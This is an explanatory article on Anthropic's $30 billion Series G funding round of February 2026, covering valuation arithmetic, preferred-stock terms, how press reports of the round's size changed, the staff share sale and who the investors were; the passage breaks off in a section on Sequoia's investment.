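# Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding round of February 2026

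## What was the Series G, and what did investors buy?

The Series G was a sale of new shares to private investors by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 12 February 2026. Investors put in $30 billion at a price that valued the whole company at $380 billion. Young companies commonly call their successive share sales Series A, Series B and so on.

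Seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. The company released Claude in March 2023 and sells it mostly to businesses and software developers, who use it to write code, analyse documents and automate office work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its Nasdaq listing that November, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

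The round followed talks in January over a smaller sum. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, a US investment firm, led it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. GIC (2026) described its stake as building on a "significant investment" in the previous round. Five days after the announcement, Orrick, the law firm that has advised Anthropic on every round since its founding, called the financing complete (*Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation*, 2026).

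Anthropic's announcement gave its run-rate revenue as $14 billion. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year, so a company that takes in about $1.17 billion in a month has a run rate of $14 billion. A company can report that figure without ever having taken in $14 billion over twelve months.

Compute means the chips and data centre capacity needed to train and run AI models. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It said it would spend part of the new money on "infrastructure expansion".

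### The earlier rounds

Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the price of each round. Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates the companies' valuations from the certificates of incorporation they file. Its dates for rounds can differ from the dates companies announced them.

| Round | Date | Raised | Full price per share | Post-money valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
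| Series A | May 2021 | $125 million | $2.57 | $0.6 billion |
| Series B | February 2023 | $982 million | $11.23 | $4.0 billion |
| Series C | May 2023 | $446 million | $11.23 | $4.6 billion |
| Series D | October 2023 | $1.05 billion | $30.00 | $14.6 billion |
| Series D, further shares | March 2024 | $270 million | $30.00 | $18.4 billion |
| Series E, Amazon only | November 2024 | $2.8 billion | $56.09 | $41.1 billion |
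| Series E | March 2025 | $4.5 billion | $56.09 | $61.5 billion |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $140.97 | $183 billion |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $259.14 | $380 billion |

The early backers were a small and unusual group. Forge lists Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the Series A investors. Its Series B list includes Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Google Ventures, an investment arm of Google's parent, Alphabet. Amazon first appears in the Series D, and many large fund managers joined in the Series F, which Anthropic (2025) announced on 2 September 2025. At that point the company put its run-rate revenue at over $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year.

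The Series G raised more than all the earlier rounds combined, which total about $23 billion according to Forge. Series G investors paid roughly a hundred times as much per share as Series A investors had paid less than five years earlier.

### How the valuation works

A pre-money valuation is the value that buyer and seller put on a company before the new investment goes in. The post-money valuation adds the investment. For the Series G the sum is:

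$350 billion (pre-money) + $30 billion (new investment) = $380 billion (post-money)

The new investors bought about 7.9% of the company, which is their $30 billion divided by the $380 billion post-money valuation. Dividing by the pre-money valuation gives 8.6%, which is too high because it leaves out the cash they added to the company's value.

Anthropic's $380 billion valuation came from a negotiated share price, not an appraisal of the business. Anthropic and the investors agreed on $259.14 for each new share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by every share in the company, old and new. This implies about 1.47 billion shares, a count that would normally include stock options employees have not yet exercised.

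Existing investors gained less than the rise in Anthropic's valuation suggests. The valuation slightly more than doubled between the Series F and the Series G, from $183 billion to $380 billion, but the share price rose by only 84%. The rest of the increase came from new shares. The implied share count grew by about 168 million between the two rounds. The Series G accounts for 128 million of those shares, and stock awards to staff probably explain much of the remainder.

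Pricing old shares at the newest price also affects the accounts of existing investors. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter of 2026, shows a gain of $12.3 billion from rising prices of its stakes in private companies, primarily its preferred stock in Anthropic. Under accounting rules, Amazon could mark up the stock it already held once others had paid more for similar stock, without selling any shares.

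### Preferred stock

The buyers of the Series G received preferred stock. If someone buys the company, or if it winds up, holders of preferred stock get their money back before holders of common stock (typically founders and employees) receive anything. Forge gives the main terms:

- A repayment claim of 1.0 times the issue price, so $259.14 for a share that cost $259.14.
- No participation. The holder either takes the repayment or converts the share into common stock and divides the proceeds with everyone else, and cannot do both.
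- Conversion into common stock at one for one.
- A dividend of 6% that does not accumulate. If the directors declare no dividend in a given year, the company owes nothing for that year.

These terms are mild. Investors who have more bargaining power or are more worried sometimes insist on two or three times their money back, or on repayment plus a share of what is left. According to Forge, every series also has the same priority for repayment, so Series G investors rank equally with those who paid $2.57 a share in 2021.

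Even mild terms give investors a good deal of protection at this scale. The preferred stock Anthropic had issued by February 2026 carried repayment claims totaling about $53 billion. Any sale that left more than that after the company paid its debts would have returned the Series G money in full. Anthropic's value could therefore have fallen 86% from the headline figure before these investors lost any principal in a sale.

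Common stock has no such minimum payout. If Anthropic were sold for $190 billion, half the headline valuation, and debts are ignored, investors who paid full price in the Series G would decline to convert to common stock and would take back their $259.14 a share. Full-price Series F investors would likewise take back $140.97 a share. On Forge's share counts, everyone else would then get about $117 a share.

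So a preferred share was worth more than a common share. The $380 billion figure doesn't reflect this difference, so it overstates what the whole company would have sold for, though probably not by much in Anthropic's case. The protection is worth more when failure or a sale at a low price is more likely, and it normally ends when the company lists on the stock market and preferred stock converts into common stock.

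Later in February the company opened a sale of staff shares, which might have shown the price gap between common stock and Series G shares. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported a price based on a $350 billion valuation, which looks like an 8% discount for common stock. However, $350 billion is also the Series G's pre-money valuation. If the company meant the pre-money figure, staff were selling at the same $259.14 per share that the new investors had paid.

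### Four kinds of Series G share

Forge's data divide the round into four sub-series, all dated 12 February 2026.

| Sub-series | Shares | Price per share | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-1 | 58.5 million | $259.14 | $15.16 billion |
| G-2 | 54.3 million | $259.14 | $14.06 billion |
| G-3 | 13.3 million | $20.93 | $278 million |
| G-4 | 2.1 million | $233.22 | $501 million |

The amounts add up to $30.0 billion, so the headline sum includes all four.

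G-1 and G-2 have the same price and, according to Forge, the same repayment, conversion and dividend terms. The most likely difference is voting rights, though this is an inference that Forge does not confirm. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes charter wording that separates "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" from the preferred stock that counts in stockholder votes, and Amazon describes its own preferred stock as nonvoting. The registration statement also provides for a non-voting class of common stock, Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners. If G-2 was non-voting, close to half of the money in the round bought shares without a vote. The vote carried little power in any case. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter as it stood before the listing, found that holders of voting preferred stock together elected one of seven directors.

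The G-3 shares were priced at $20.93, while other investors in the round paid $259.14. The Series E, the Series F and the Series H of May 2026 also included shares at $20.93, even as the full price rose from $56.09 to $589.01. A price that stays fixed through a tenfold rise almost certainly comes from an old contract. The most likely source is convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon held such notes from Anthropic, and according to Amazon's quarterly report, portions of them became nonvoting preferred stock in the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the quarters of the Series E and the Series G. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* reports that Anthropic's latest funding round triggered the 2026 conversion.

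The amounts are roughly consistent with Amazon's notes having converted into the G-3 shares. Whoever received those shares had a paper gain of about $3.2 billion on the day. Amazon recorded $4.5 billion for the quarter under the heading that covers its converted notes, so the G-3 shares could account for most of that sum, but not all of it. Neither Forge nor Amazon explicitly links the notes to the G-3 shares.

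The G-4 price of $233.22 is 90% of the full price, to the cent. A 10% discount to the next round is a common term in convertible notes, and Anthropic had issued shares at the same discount in the Series D ($27.00 against $30.00) and the Series E ($50.48 against $56.09). The G-4 shares may also have replaced a loan.

If both guesses are right, about $779 million of the $30 billion was money that Anthropic had already borrowed, and the other $29.2 billion was new investment. Buyers at the full price would then have got about 7.7% of the company, and all Series G shares together, including the cheaper ones, would have made up about 8.7%. The usual figure of 7.9% falls between the two because it is calculated as if everyone paid $259.14.

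Anthropic split its shares ten for one on 17 September 2026, as the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). These prices must therefore be divided by ten to compare them with today's share price. The full Series G price is about $25.91 after the split, compared with $83.00 when Anthropic (2026) sold stock to the public in November.

### Where the round ranks

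The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation* called the Series G the second-largest private funding round in history. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, had raised the largest, $40 billion, in March 2025.

The Series G has since fallen to fourth at best in that ranking, behind two later rounds and an earlier one by OpenAI. Forge now lists a $122 billion round for OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H on 28 May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion and $589.01 a share, with GIC and Coatue again among the lead investors.

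## How did the round grow from $10 billion to $30 billion?

The first reports of the round, on 7 January 2026, put it at $10 billion. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced $30 billion at the same price per share. In between, reporters relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic repeatedly declined to comment.

### The first reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported the planned round, and Hu and Sophia (2026) relayed the news for Reuters the same day in *Anthropic plans new fundraise at $350 billion valuation, sources say*. According to the report, Anthropic planned to raise $10 billion in a round led by GIC and Coatue. The deal could close within weeks, though its size and terms could change. Two people confirmed the $350 billion valuation to Reuters directly.

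Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) specified that the $350 billion was a pre-money valuation. Several people told Bloomberg the valuation and the names of the lead investors, but only one told it that the round would be $10 billion.

CNBC reported that Anthropic had already signed a term sheet, according to The Gentle Light's summary of the story, *Anthropic signs term sheet for $10 billion at $350 billion valuation*. A term sheet is a short document in which a company and its lead investors agree on the price and main conditions before lawyers draft the full contracts. Most of its terms usually aren't legally binding, but a company that backs out will find it harder to raise money from the same investors again.

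The $350 billion valuation was about two months old. Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion at that valuation, according to the financial news site Caproasia.

### Late January: past the target

On 18 January the Financial Times reported a target of $25 billion or more, according to Verdict. This was more than double the $10 billion reported eleven days earlier, mostly because the Financial Times included money from Microsoft and Nvidia. PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic’s $25 Billion Funding Round* gives the newspaper's breakdown as up to $15 billion from those two companies and another $10 billion from venture capital firms and other investors. The Wall Street Journal had treated the Microsoft and Nvidia money as a separate deal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Double Valuation in New Funding Round*. Both newspapers were describing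 the same $10 billion from other investors.

The reports also differed on how much the valuation had risen since September. Reuters said it had nearly doubled, while the Financial Times said it had more than doubled. Reuters was comparing $350 billion with the Series F's post-money valuation of $183 billion, but $350 billion is more than double the pre-money valuation of $170 billion.

Stock News' *AI Unicorn Anthropic's Latest Funding Frenzy*, published a few days later on 22 January, cites several people who said that commitments had passed the $10 billion target for investment firms. Some of them expected the total, including Microsoft and Nvidia, to pass $20 billion easily.

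On 27 January, CNBC and the Financial Times reported different sizes for the round. CNBC, citing three people, reported that it had closed at between $10 billion and $15 billion, with more to come if Microsoft and Nvidia contributed. Crypto Craft's *Anthropic closes latest funding round above $10 billion and could go higher* reproduces the opening of that story. The Financial Times reported about $20 billion from venture capitalists and other investors, double the original target. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times story, Anthropic meant to lock in a first $10 billion to $15 billion as early as that day and complete the rest over the following weeks. CNBC was probably describing the first instalment of the total that the Financial Times reported.

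Anthropic's corporate filings fit this reading. A Delaware company has to authorise a new class of preferred stock in its certificate of incorporation before it can issue any. Forge's data from those filings, reproduced on the market-data page *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, show an entry for the Series G on 26 January, the day before the two reports. The issue price in that entry was $259.1364, the same as in the entry for 12 February.

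The Financial Times reported an estimate that the round was five to six times oversubscribed, according to Particle's *Anthropic Closes $10–15 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation*. Against the first target of $10 billion, that would mean investors requested $50 billion to $60 billion. Actual demand was probably lower, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they request tend to ask for more than they want.

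### February: the final total

On 6 February Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was finalizing a round likely to exceed $20 billion and to close as soon as the following week. Bloomberg said the deal had "not yet officially closed", which seems to conflict with CNBC's account of 27 January unless CNBC meant only the first stage. Reuters repeated the report but said it could not immediately verify it (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic’s more than $20 billion funding to close*).

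Investors were still negotiating to join the round in its final days. On 10 February, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). A day later, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) still gave the total as "more than $20 billion". On 12 February, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion.

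Investors joining late could explain part of the jump from $20 billion to $30 billion, but a difference in what was counted probably explains more. Anthropic's total includes "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money, which the Financial Times's $20 billion figure appears to have left out. The original $10 billion target also excluded Microsoft and Nvidia, so the money from other investors grew less than threefold.

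Reporters had the price and the two lead investors right from the first day, but the size of the round was much less certain, as they warned.

### Why sell more shares at the same price?

When investors wanted more shares than Anthropic was offering, the company sold more instead of raising the price. The pre-money valuation stayed at $350 billion from the first report to the last.

Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly as the round expanded. Run-rate revenue had passed $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to PE Insights' *Investors pile into Anthropic as revenues top $9bn run rate*, and was $14 billion on the day of the announcement, according to Anthropic. Late investors therefore paid the January price for a company with considerably more sales.

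Anthropic's previous round also grew without a change in the pre-money valuation. In August 2025 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the expected Series F at $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion, still at a pre-money valuation of $170 billion. Doing this in two consecutive rounds suggests a deliberate choice, although the company's reasons can only be inferred.

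The share price probably stayed the same partly because GIC and Coatue had already agreed to it in a signed term sheet. Trying to raise it would have given them an opening to renegotiate the other terms. Anthropic could have created a separate, more expensive class of shares for later investors, but investors who join the same round within weeks of each other normally expect to pay the same price.

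Anthropic was also eager to raise money quickly, which *Anthropic closes in on $20B round* (Fernholz, 2026) attributed to competition between AI developers and the continuing cost of compute. Negotiating a new price would have taken time, and OpenAI was in talks to raise as much as $100 billion from some of the same investors.

A fixed price also lets the company choose its shareholders. When investors want more shares than are on offer at that price, management decides who can invest and how much, whereas an auction would give the shares to the highest bidders. Management can then favour investors it expects to hold for years or to buy again later.

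Finally, Anthropic had to consider a possible IPO, which it had already hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for. A company that charges the most anyone will pay in a private round has to list above that price or explain to staff and investors why their shares have fallen. Setting a somewhat lower price in the private round reduces that risk.

### What the larger round cost existing owners

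Issuing new shares reduces every existing owner's percentage of the company, which is called dilution. The table shows the effect for three sizes of round, all at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. For simplicity, the figures use a price of $259.14 for every share, although small blocks of Series G shares sold for less.

| Amount raised | New shares | Post-money valuation | Sold to new investors | What a 1% stake becomes |
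| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 38.6 million | $360 billion | 2.8% | 0.97% |
| $20 billion | 77.2 million | $370 billion | 5.4% | 0.95% |
| $30 billion | 115.8 million | $380 billion | 7.9% | 0.92% |

Tripling the round therefore reduced existing owners' combined stake by about another 5 percentage points. To raise $30 billion by selling only the 2.8% that a $10 billion round would have sold, Anthropic would have needed a pre-money valuation of $1.05 trillion.

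Existing owners were diluted, but their stakes kept their value on paper. A 1% stake was worth $3.5 billion before the round and is worth the same in every row of the table, because its owner now has a smaller share of a company with more cash. If $259.14 was a fair price, existing owners lost no money, though they gave up some voting power and some future gains.

If the price was too low, the existing owners lose value, and they lose more in a larger round. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company was worth $450 billion before the new money. In a $10 billion round, investors would have received shares worth $12.8 billion, with the extra $2.8 billion coming from the existing owners. In a $30 billion round, they would have received shares worth $37.9 billion, and the existing owners would have lost $7.9 billion. Heavy demand is a sign that the shares are underpriced, so the case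 for holding the price weakens as demand grows.

In the Series H of May 2026, investors paid $589.01 a share. Had Anthropic raised only $10 billion in February and waited until May to raise the other $20 billion at that price, it would have sold about 34 million shares for the $20 billion instead of 77 million. The difference is roughly 3% of the company.

That comparison relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in February that the price would more than double. It also assumes that Anthropic would have been worth as much in May without the extra $20 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly seeking to raise $10B at $350B valuation* (2026) had suggested that the round could be the last before the company went public. A developer that needs enormous amounts of compute takes a risk when it turns down money, because investors can change their minds faster than it can build data centres.

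### The employee share sale

While the round was still open, Anthropic was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares through a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares from many holders at a set price during a set period. Mascarenhas and Ghaffary (2026) reported the plan for Bloomberg on 4 February in *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 bil valuation*, citing one person.

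The sale, planned at $5 billion to $6 billion, opened later that month. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, current and former employees with at least a year at the company could sell shares to outside investors.

In the staff sale, buyers paid employees for shares that already existed, so none of the money went to Anthropic and the sale did not dilute other shareholders. In the Series G, Anthropic issued new shares and received the cash. It is therefore wrong to add the two together and say that Anthropic raised $36 billion.

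Letting employees sell shares could still help the company keep them. Staff at a private company can own valuable shares but lack the cash to buy a house, which gives them a reason to leave for an employer whose shares they can sell. Mascarenhas and Ghaffary described such sales as increasingly popular in the competition for AI staff, and noted that OpenAI had run one worth $6.6 billion in October 2025.

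Their source said that the $350 billion valuation was pre-money and was the one under discussion in the funding round, but warned that it could still change. After the sale opened, TechBriefly (2026) also described the valuation as pre-money. This suggests that staff sold at the full Series G price of $259.14 a share, without a discount.

If employees did get the full price, the buyers probably paid as much for common stock as Series G investors had paid for preferred stock, which was reasonable because a public listing was expected.

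Bloomberg reported that investors bought less than the $6 billion of employee shares they had hoped to, because employees were keeping their shares for the IPO, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

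## Who put in the money?

Anthropic named 39 investors when it announced the Series G: two leads, five co-leads, 30 "significant investors", and Microsoft and Nvidia. The full shareholder list is much longer. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) counted more than 200 investors across all of Anthropic's rounds, and *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) put the number at roughly 270, excluding the largest holders. Some smaller investors bought through special-purpose vehicles, which pool several people's money to buy one stake and normally appear on the shareholder register under a single name.

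The table groups the 39 investors by type and separates those that Anthropic had also named in the Series F, five months earlier. Some firms would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of investor | Named in both Series F and Series G | Named in Series G only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned or state-backed funds | GIC (lead), Qatar Investment Authority | MGX (co-lead), Temasek |
| Hedge funds, trading firms and similar investors | Coatue (lead), Altimeter, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, XN | D. E. Shaw Ventures (co-lead), Dragoneer (co-lead), Alpha Wave Global, Appaloosa, Whale Rock Capital |
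| Venture capital and growth investors | ICONIQ (co-lead), General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed | Founders Fund (co-lead), Accel, Addition, AMP PBC, Bessemer, Greenoaks, Menlo Ventures, NX1 Capital, Sequoia |
| Mutual fund and asset managers | Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, Fidelity | Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Sands Capital |
| Private equity firms | Blackstone, TPG | TowerBrook |
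| Banks' investment funds | Goldman Sachs | JPMorganChase |
| Technology companies | | Microsoft, Nvidia |

### What leading a round means

A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and signs the term sheet. It usually examines the company's accounts and contracts more closely than anyone else and buys a large block of shares. Most other investors accept the terms the lead negotiated.

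GIC and Coatue led the Series G, meaning that they helped set its price. Companies often give the looser title of "co-lead" to investors who put in large sums, whether or not they helped set the price. MGX, one of the co-leads, is very unlikely to have done so, since it was still in talks two days before the announcement. Its reported investment of hundreds of millions of dollars was at most about 3% of the round.

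An investor can lead a round of this size without paying for most of it. By October 2026, GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic and owned about 1% of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). That total covers three rounds, and even all of it would have been only about 15% of the Series G.

ICONIQ, a co-lead, had invested over $6 billion since the Series F, which was more than GIC and the largest deal in ICONIQ's history. That figure is also a total across rounds, so we can't tell from it how much ICONIQ invested in February.

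### What each kind of investor wants

Venture capital firms normally invest early, when a small sum buys a large stake and the gains from one success can cover the losses from many failures. Spark Capital put $75 million into Anthropic in 2023. By October 2026 its stake was worth $7 billion, according to The Business Times.

Nobody could expect a return like that from the Series G, because a tenfold gain would require Anthropic to be worth at least $3.8 trillion. Venture firms that bought at this stage accepted a smaller possible multiple in exchange for a lower risk of losing everything, and they could invest far more at once. Some were also protecting earlier stakes from dilution. An investor that owned 1% of Anthropic before the round had to spend $300 million to own 1% after it.

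Hedge funds such as Coatue and D1 invest in both public and private companies, so they can buy before an IPO and keep or add to their shares afterwards. Philippe Laffont, Coatue's founder, pointed to Anthropic's work on AI systems for businesses and on agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks largely by itself.

Fidelity and Baillie Gifford manage the public's savings. If a company as large as Anthropic goes public, they will want to own it in many of their funds, and a private round lets them buy some of the shares early. US rules let a mutual fund hold at most 15% of its assets in investments it cannot sell quickly, which gives these managers a reason to prefer companies close to an IPO. Anthropic benefits too, because such funds often hold shares for years.

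Private equity firms usually buy whole companies and run them. Blackstone, TPG and TowerBrook could buy only small stakes in Anthropic, but they own many businesses that might become Claude customers.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley both invested in the Series G through their investment arms. Anthropic later named both banks on the cover of its registration statement as underwriters, the firms that sell the shares in an IPO. Both are regular choices for large listings, and banks have to keep investing and underwriting separate, so this doesn't show that investing won them the work. JPMorganChase invested partly through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, a programme for industries the bank considers important to US national security.

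### Who came back

Seventeen of the 21 firms named in the Series F invested again, counting T. Rowe Price's two divisions as one firm. GIC and Coatue, which had been "significant investors" in September, led the new round. ICONIQ went from lead to co-lead, while Fidelity and Lightspeed, which had co-led the Series F, joined the other investors.

The four missing firms are General Atlantic, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, T. Rowe Price and WCM Investment Management. Their absence does not mean they sold their shares or turned down the round. Anthropic named only investors it considered significant, so a firm that bought a small amount would not appear.

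Some Series G investors missing from the Series F list had backed Anthropic before. Menlo Ventures, for example, took part in the Series E, according to *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters guide to the shareholders republished by KSL. The most prominent additions were four of the five co-leads and Sequoia, which had already backed rival AI developers.

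### Money from governments

Four of the named investors manage money for governments. GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and Temasek is an investment company owned by Singapore's finance ministry. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. MGX is a technology investor backed by the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

State funds suit a company that needs very large sums, because few other investors can invest a billion dollars at a time without having to return the money by a fixed date. GIC (2026) calls its method "lifecycle" investing. After Anthropic's listing, Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology group, said that GIC had joined three rounds in less than a year and would remain a shareholder. "We invest across multiple rounds, through the IPO and beyond," he wrote (quoted in Chong, 2026, *'IPO and beyond'*).

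A government can also want things an ordinary fund doesn't, such as influence over an important technology or help building an industry at home. This matters more when the government is authoritarian, a problem Anthropic's chief executive had raised seven months before the Series G.

On 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes its main passages. Amodei accepted that the plan would enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it."

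He argued that Anthropic needed the money. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and wrote that without that money, staying among the leading developers would be "substantially harder". He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its principles. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal". According to The American Bazaar, CNBC had earlier reported that Anthropic turned down Saudi money. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the message as evidence that even companies that had staked their reputation on ethics were giving up their principles to pay for infrastructure.

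Amodei's earlier writing raises a harder problem than the charge of hypocrisy. He had argued that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly to prevent human rights abuses under authoritarian governments. Although a small shareholder does not set those terms, a company has a reason to avoid offending a fund it expects to ask for more money next year, even if that fund has no vote.

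QIA was named among the Series F investors six weeks after Amodei's message, and MGX joined in the Series G. By then his argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looked weaker. Investors had reportedly asked to put in several times the original $10 billion, so if Anthropic had turned the Gulf funds away, others would probably have bought their shares. The sums reported for MGX were also too small to make much difference to whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier.

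The argument is stronger when applied to several years of fundraising. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's most recent valuation was $61.5 billion, and he couldn't have known how easily the next rounds would fill. Refusing a fund once also makes it harder to approach later, and Anthropic went on to raise $65 billion in May 2026 and about $81 billion in its IPO.

MGX reportedly invested less than $1 billion, which would have bought less than 0.3% of the company. Such a small stake also limits the harm, because it reduces both Abu Dhabi's profit and its influence. No comparable figure is available for QIA.

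### The firm that declined

At least one investor, 1789 Capital, turned down the Series G for political reasons, citing Anthropic's support for AI regulation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026). Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025) reports that the firm was founded to combine investing with conservative political values, and that Donald Trump Jr., the US president's eldest son, became a partner in November 2024.

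1789 Capital's refusal to invest had little financial effect. The firm had just passed $1 billion in assets in September 2025, so even all the money it managed would have made up roughly 3% of the round. But the refusal showed that Anthropic's views on regulation could put off investors close to the Trump administration.

Anthropic's shareholders were soon divided over its refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Mathews spoke to six investors in early March, too few to represent them all, and they disagreed about how much profit Anthropic should give up for its principles. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company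 money. Lightspeed and ICONIQ contacted other shareholders to look for a solution.

### Why Amazon and Google own the most

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, are not among the 39 names. At the IPO in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All of their shares are non-voting.

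| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake at the IPO | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Shares | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Invested before the IPO | about $18 billion | about $23 billion |
| Bought alongside the IPO | none reported | about $10 billion |

The shares sold in the Series G total about 1.28 billion after the ten-for-one split, fewer than either company owns. For comparison, Menlo and Lightspeed, two of the largest venture capital holders, each had a stake worth $25 billion after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

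Amazon and Google own so much mainly because they bought much of their stock earlier and at lower prices. Google paid an average of about $14 a share, based on what it invested before the IPO and the shares it received. The same calculation gives about $9 for Amazon, but the true figure is lower because part of its $18 billion bought notes that have not yet become shares. Full-price Series G investors paid $25.91 on the same basis.

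Amazon and Google also invest through their own agreements with Anthropic, which are tied to wider business deals. In April 2026, two months after the Series G, Amazon agreed to invest up to $20 billion more and Google up to $40 billion, according to KSL. Google paid $10 billion of that at the start and can make the other $30 billion depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic and sell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, so they can profit from Anthropic's growth even if its shares do badly.

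Amazon's absence from the list may also partly reflect how the round was presented. Amazon probably received the cheap G-3 shares in February, when some of its convertible notes turned into stock. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the notes that remained at the IPO could become a fixed 1.84 billion shares. At $83 a share, those are worth about $153 billion.

Lichtenberg reports that Amazon would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, if all the notes converted. That is only 1.54 billion shares more than its 14.6% stake at the IPO, so that stake appears to already include about 300 million shares from the notes. Amazon cannot convert the rest for now because its agreement allows conversion only while its stake is no more than 12%. It could have waived that limit for the IPO but chose not to.

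The percentages also depend on which shares are counted. If 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, there are about 13.3 billion in all, worth $1.1 trillion at the IPO price. The usual valuation of $1.5 trillion must include shares that Anthropic had not yet issued, such as those promised to staff and noteholders. Amazon's stake is about 11% of that larger total, and Google's is about 10%.

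Both companies also develop AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that they could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts of interest that had worried regulators.

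## Why did Sequoia invest in a rival of companies it already backed?

In mid-January 2026, reports named Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, as a new investor in the Series G. This was surprising because Sequoia already owned shares in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Venture firms had traditionally avoided backing direct competitors, and in 2020 Sequoia had given up a $21 million investment to avoid doing so.

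Sequoia declined to comment on its stake in October 2026, so any account of its motives is partly inference. The most likely explanation is that its new leaders wanted to invest in a company their predecessor had passed over, when many other investors had already stopped following the old rule against backing rivals.

### New leaders and a late start

Sequoia first backed OpenAI in 2021, according to Bloomberg. It later joined a $6 billion round for xAI, as Mascarenhas reported in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*. But it stayed out of Anthropic under its head, Roelof Botha, who had warned against concentrating venture capital in a few highly valued startups, according to The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise*.

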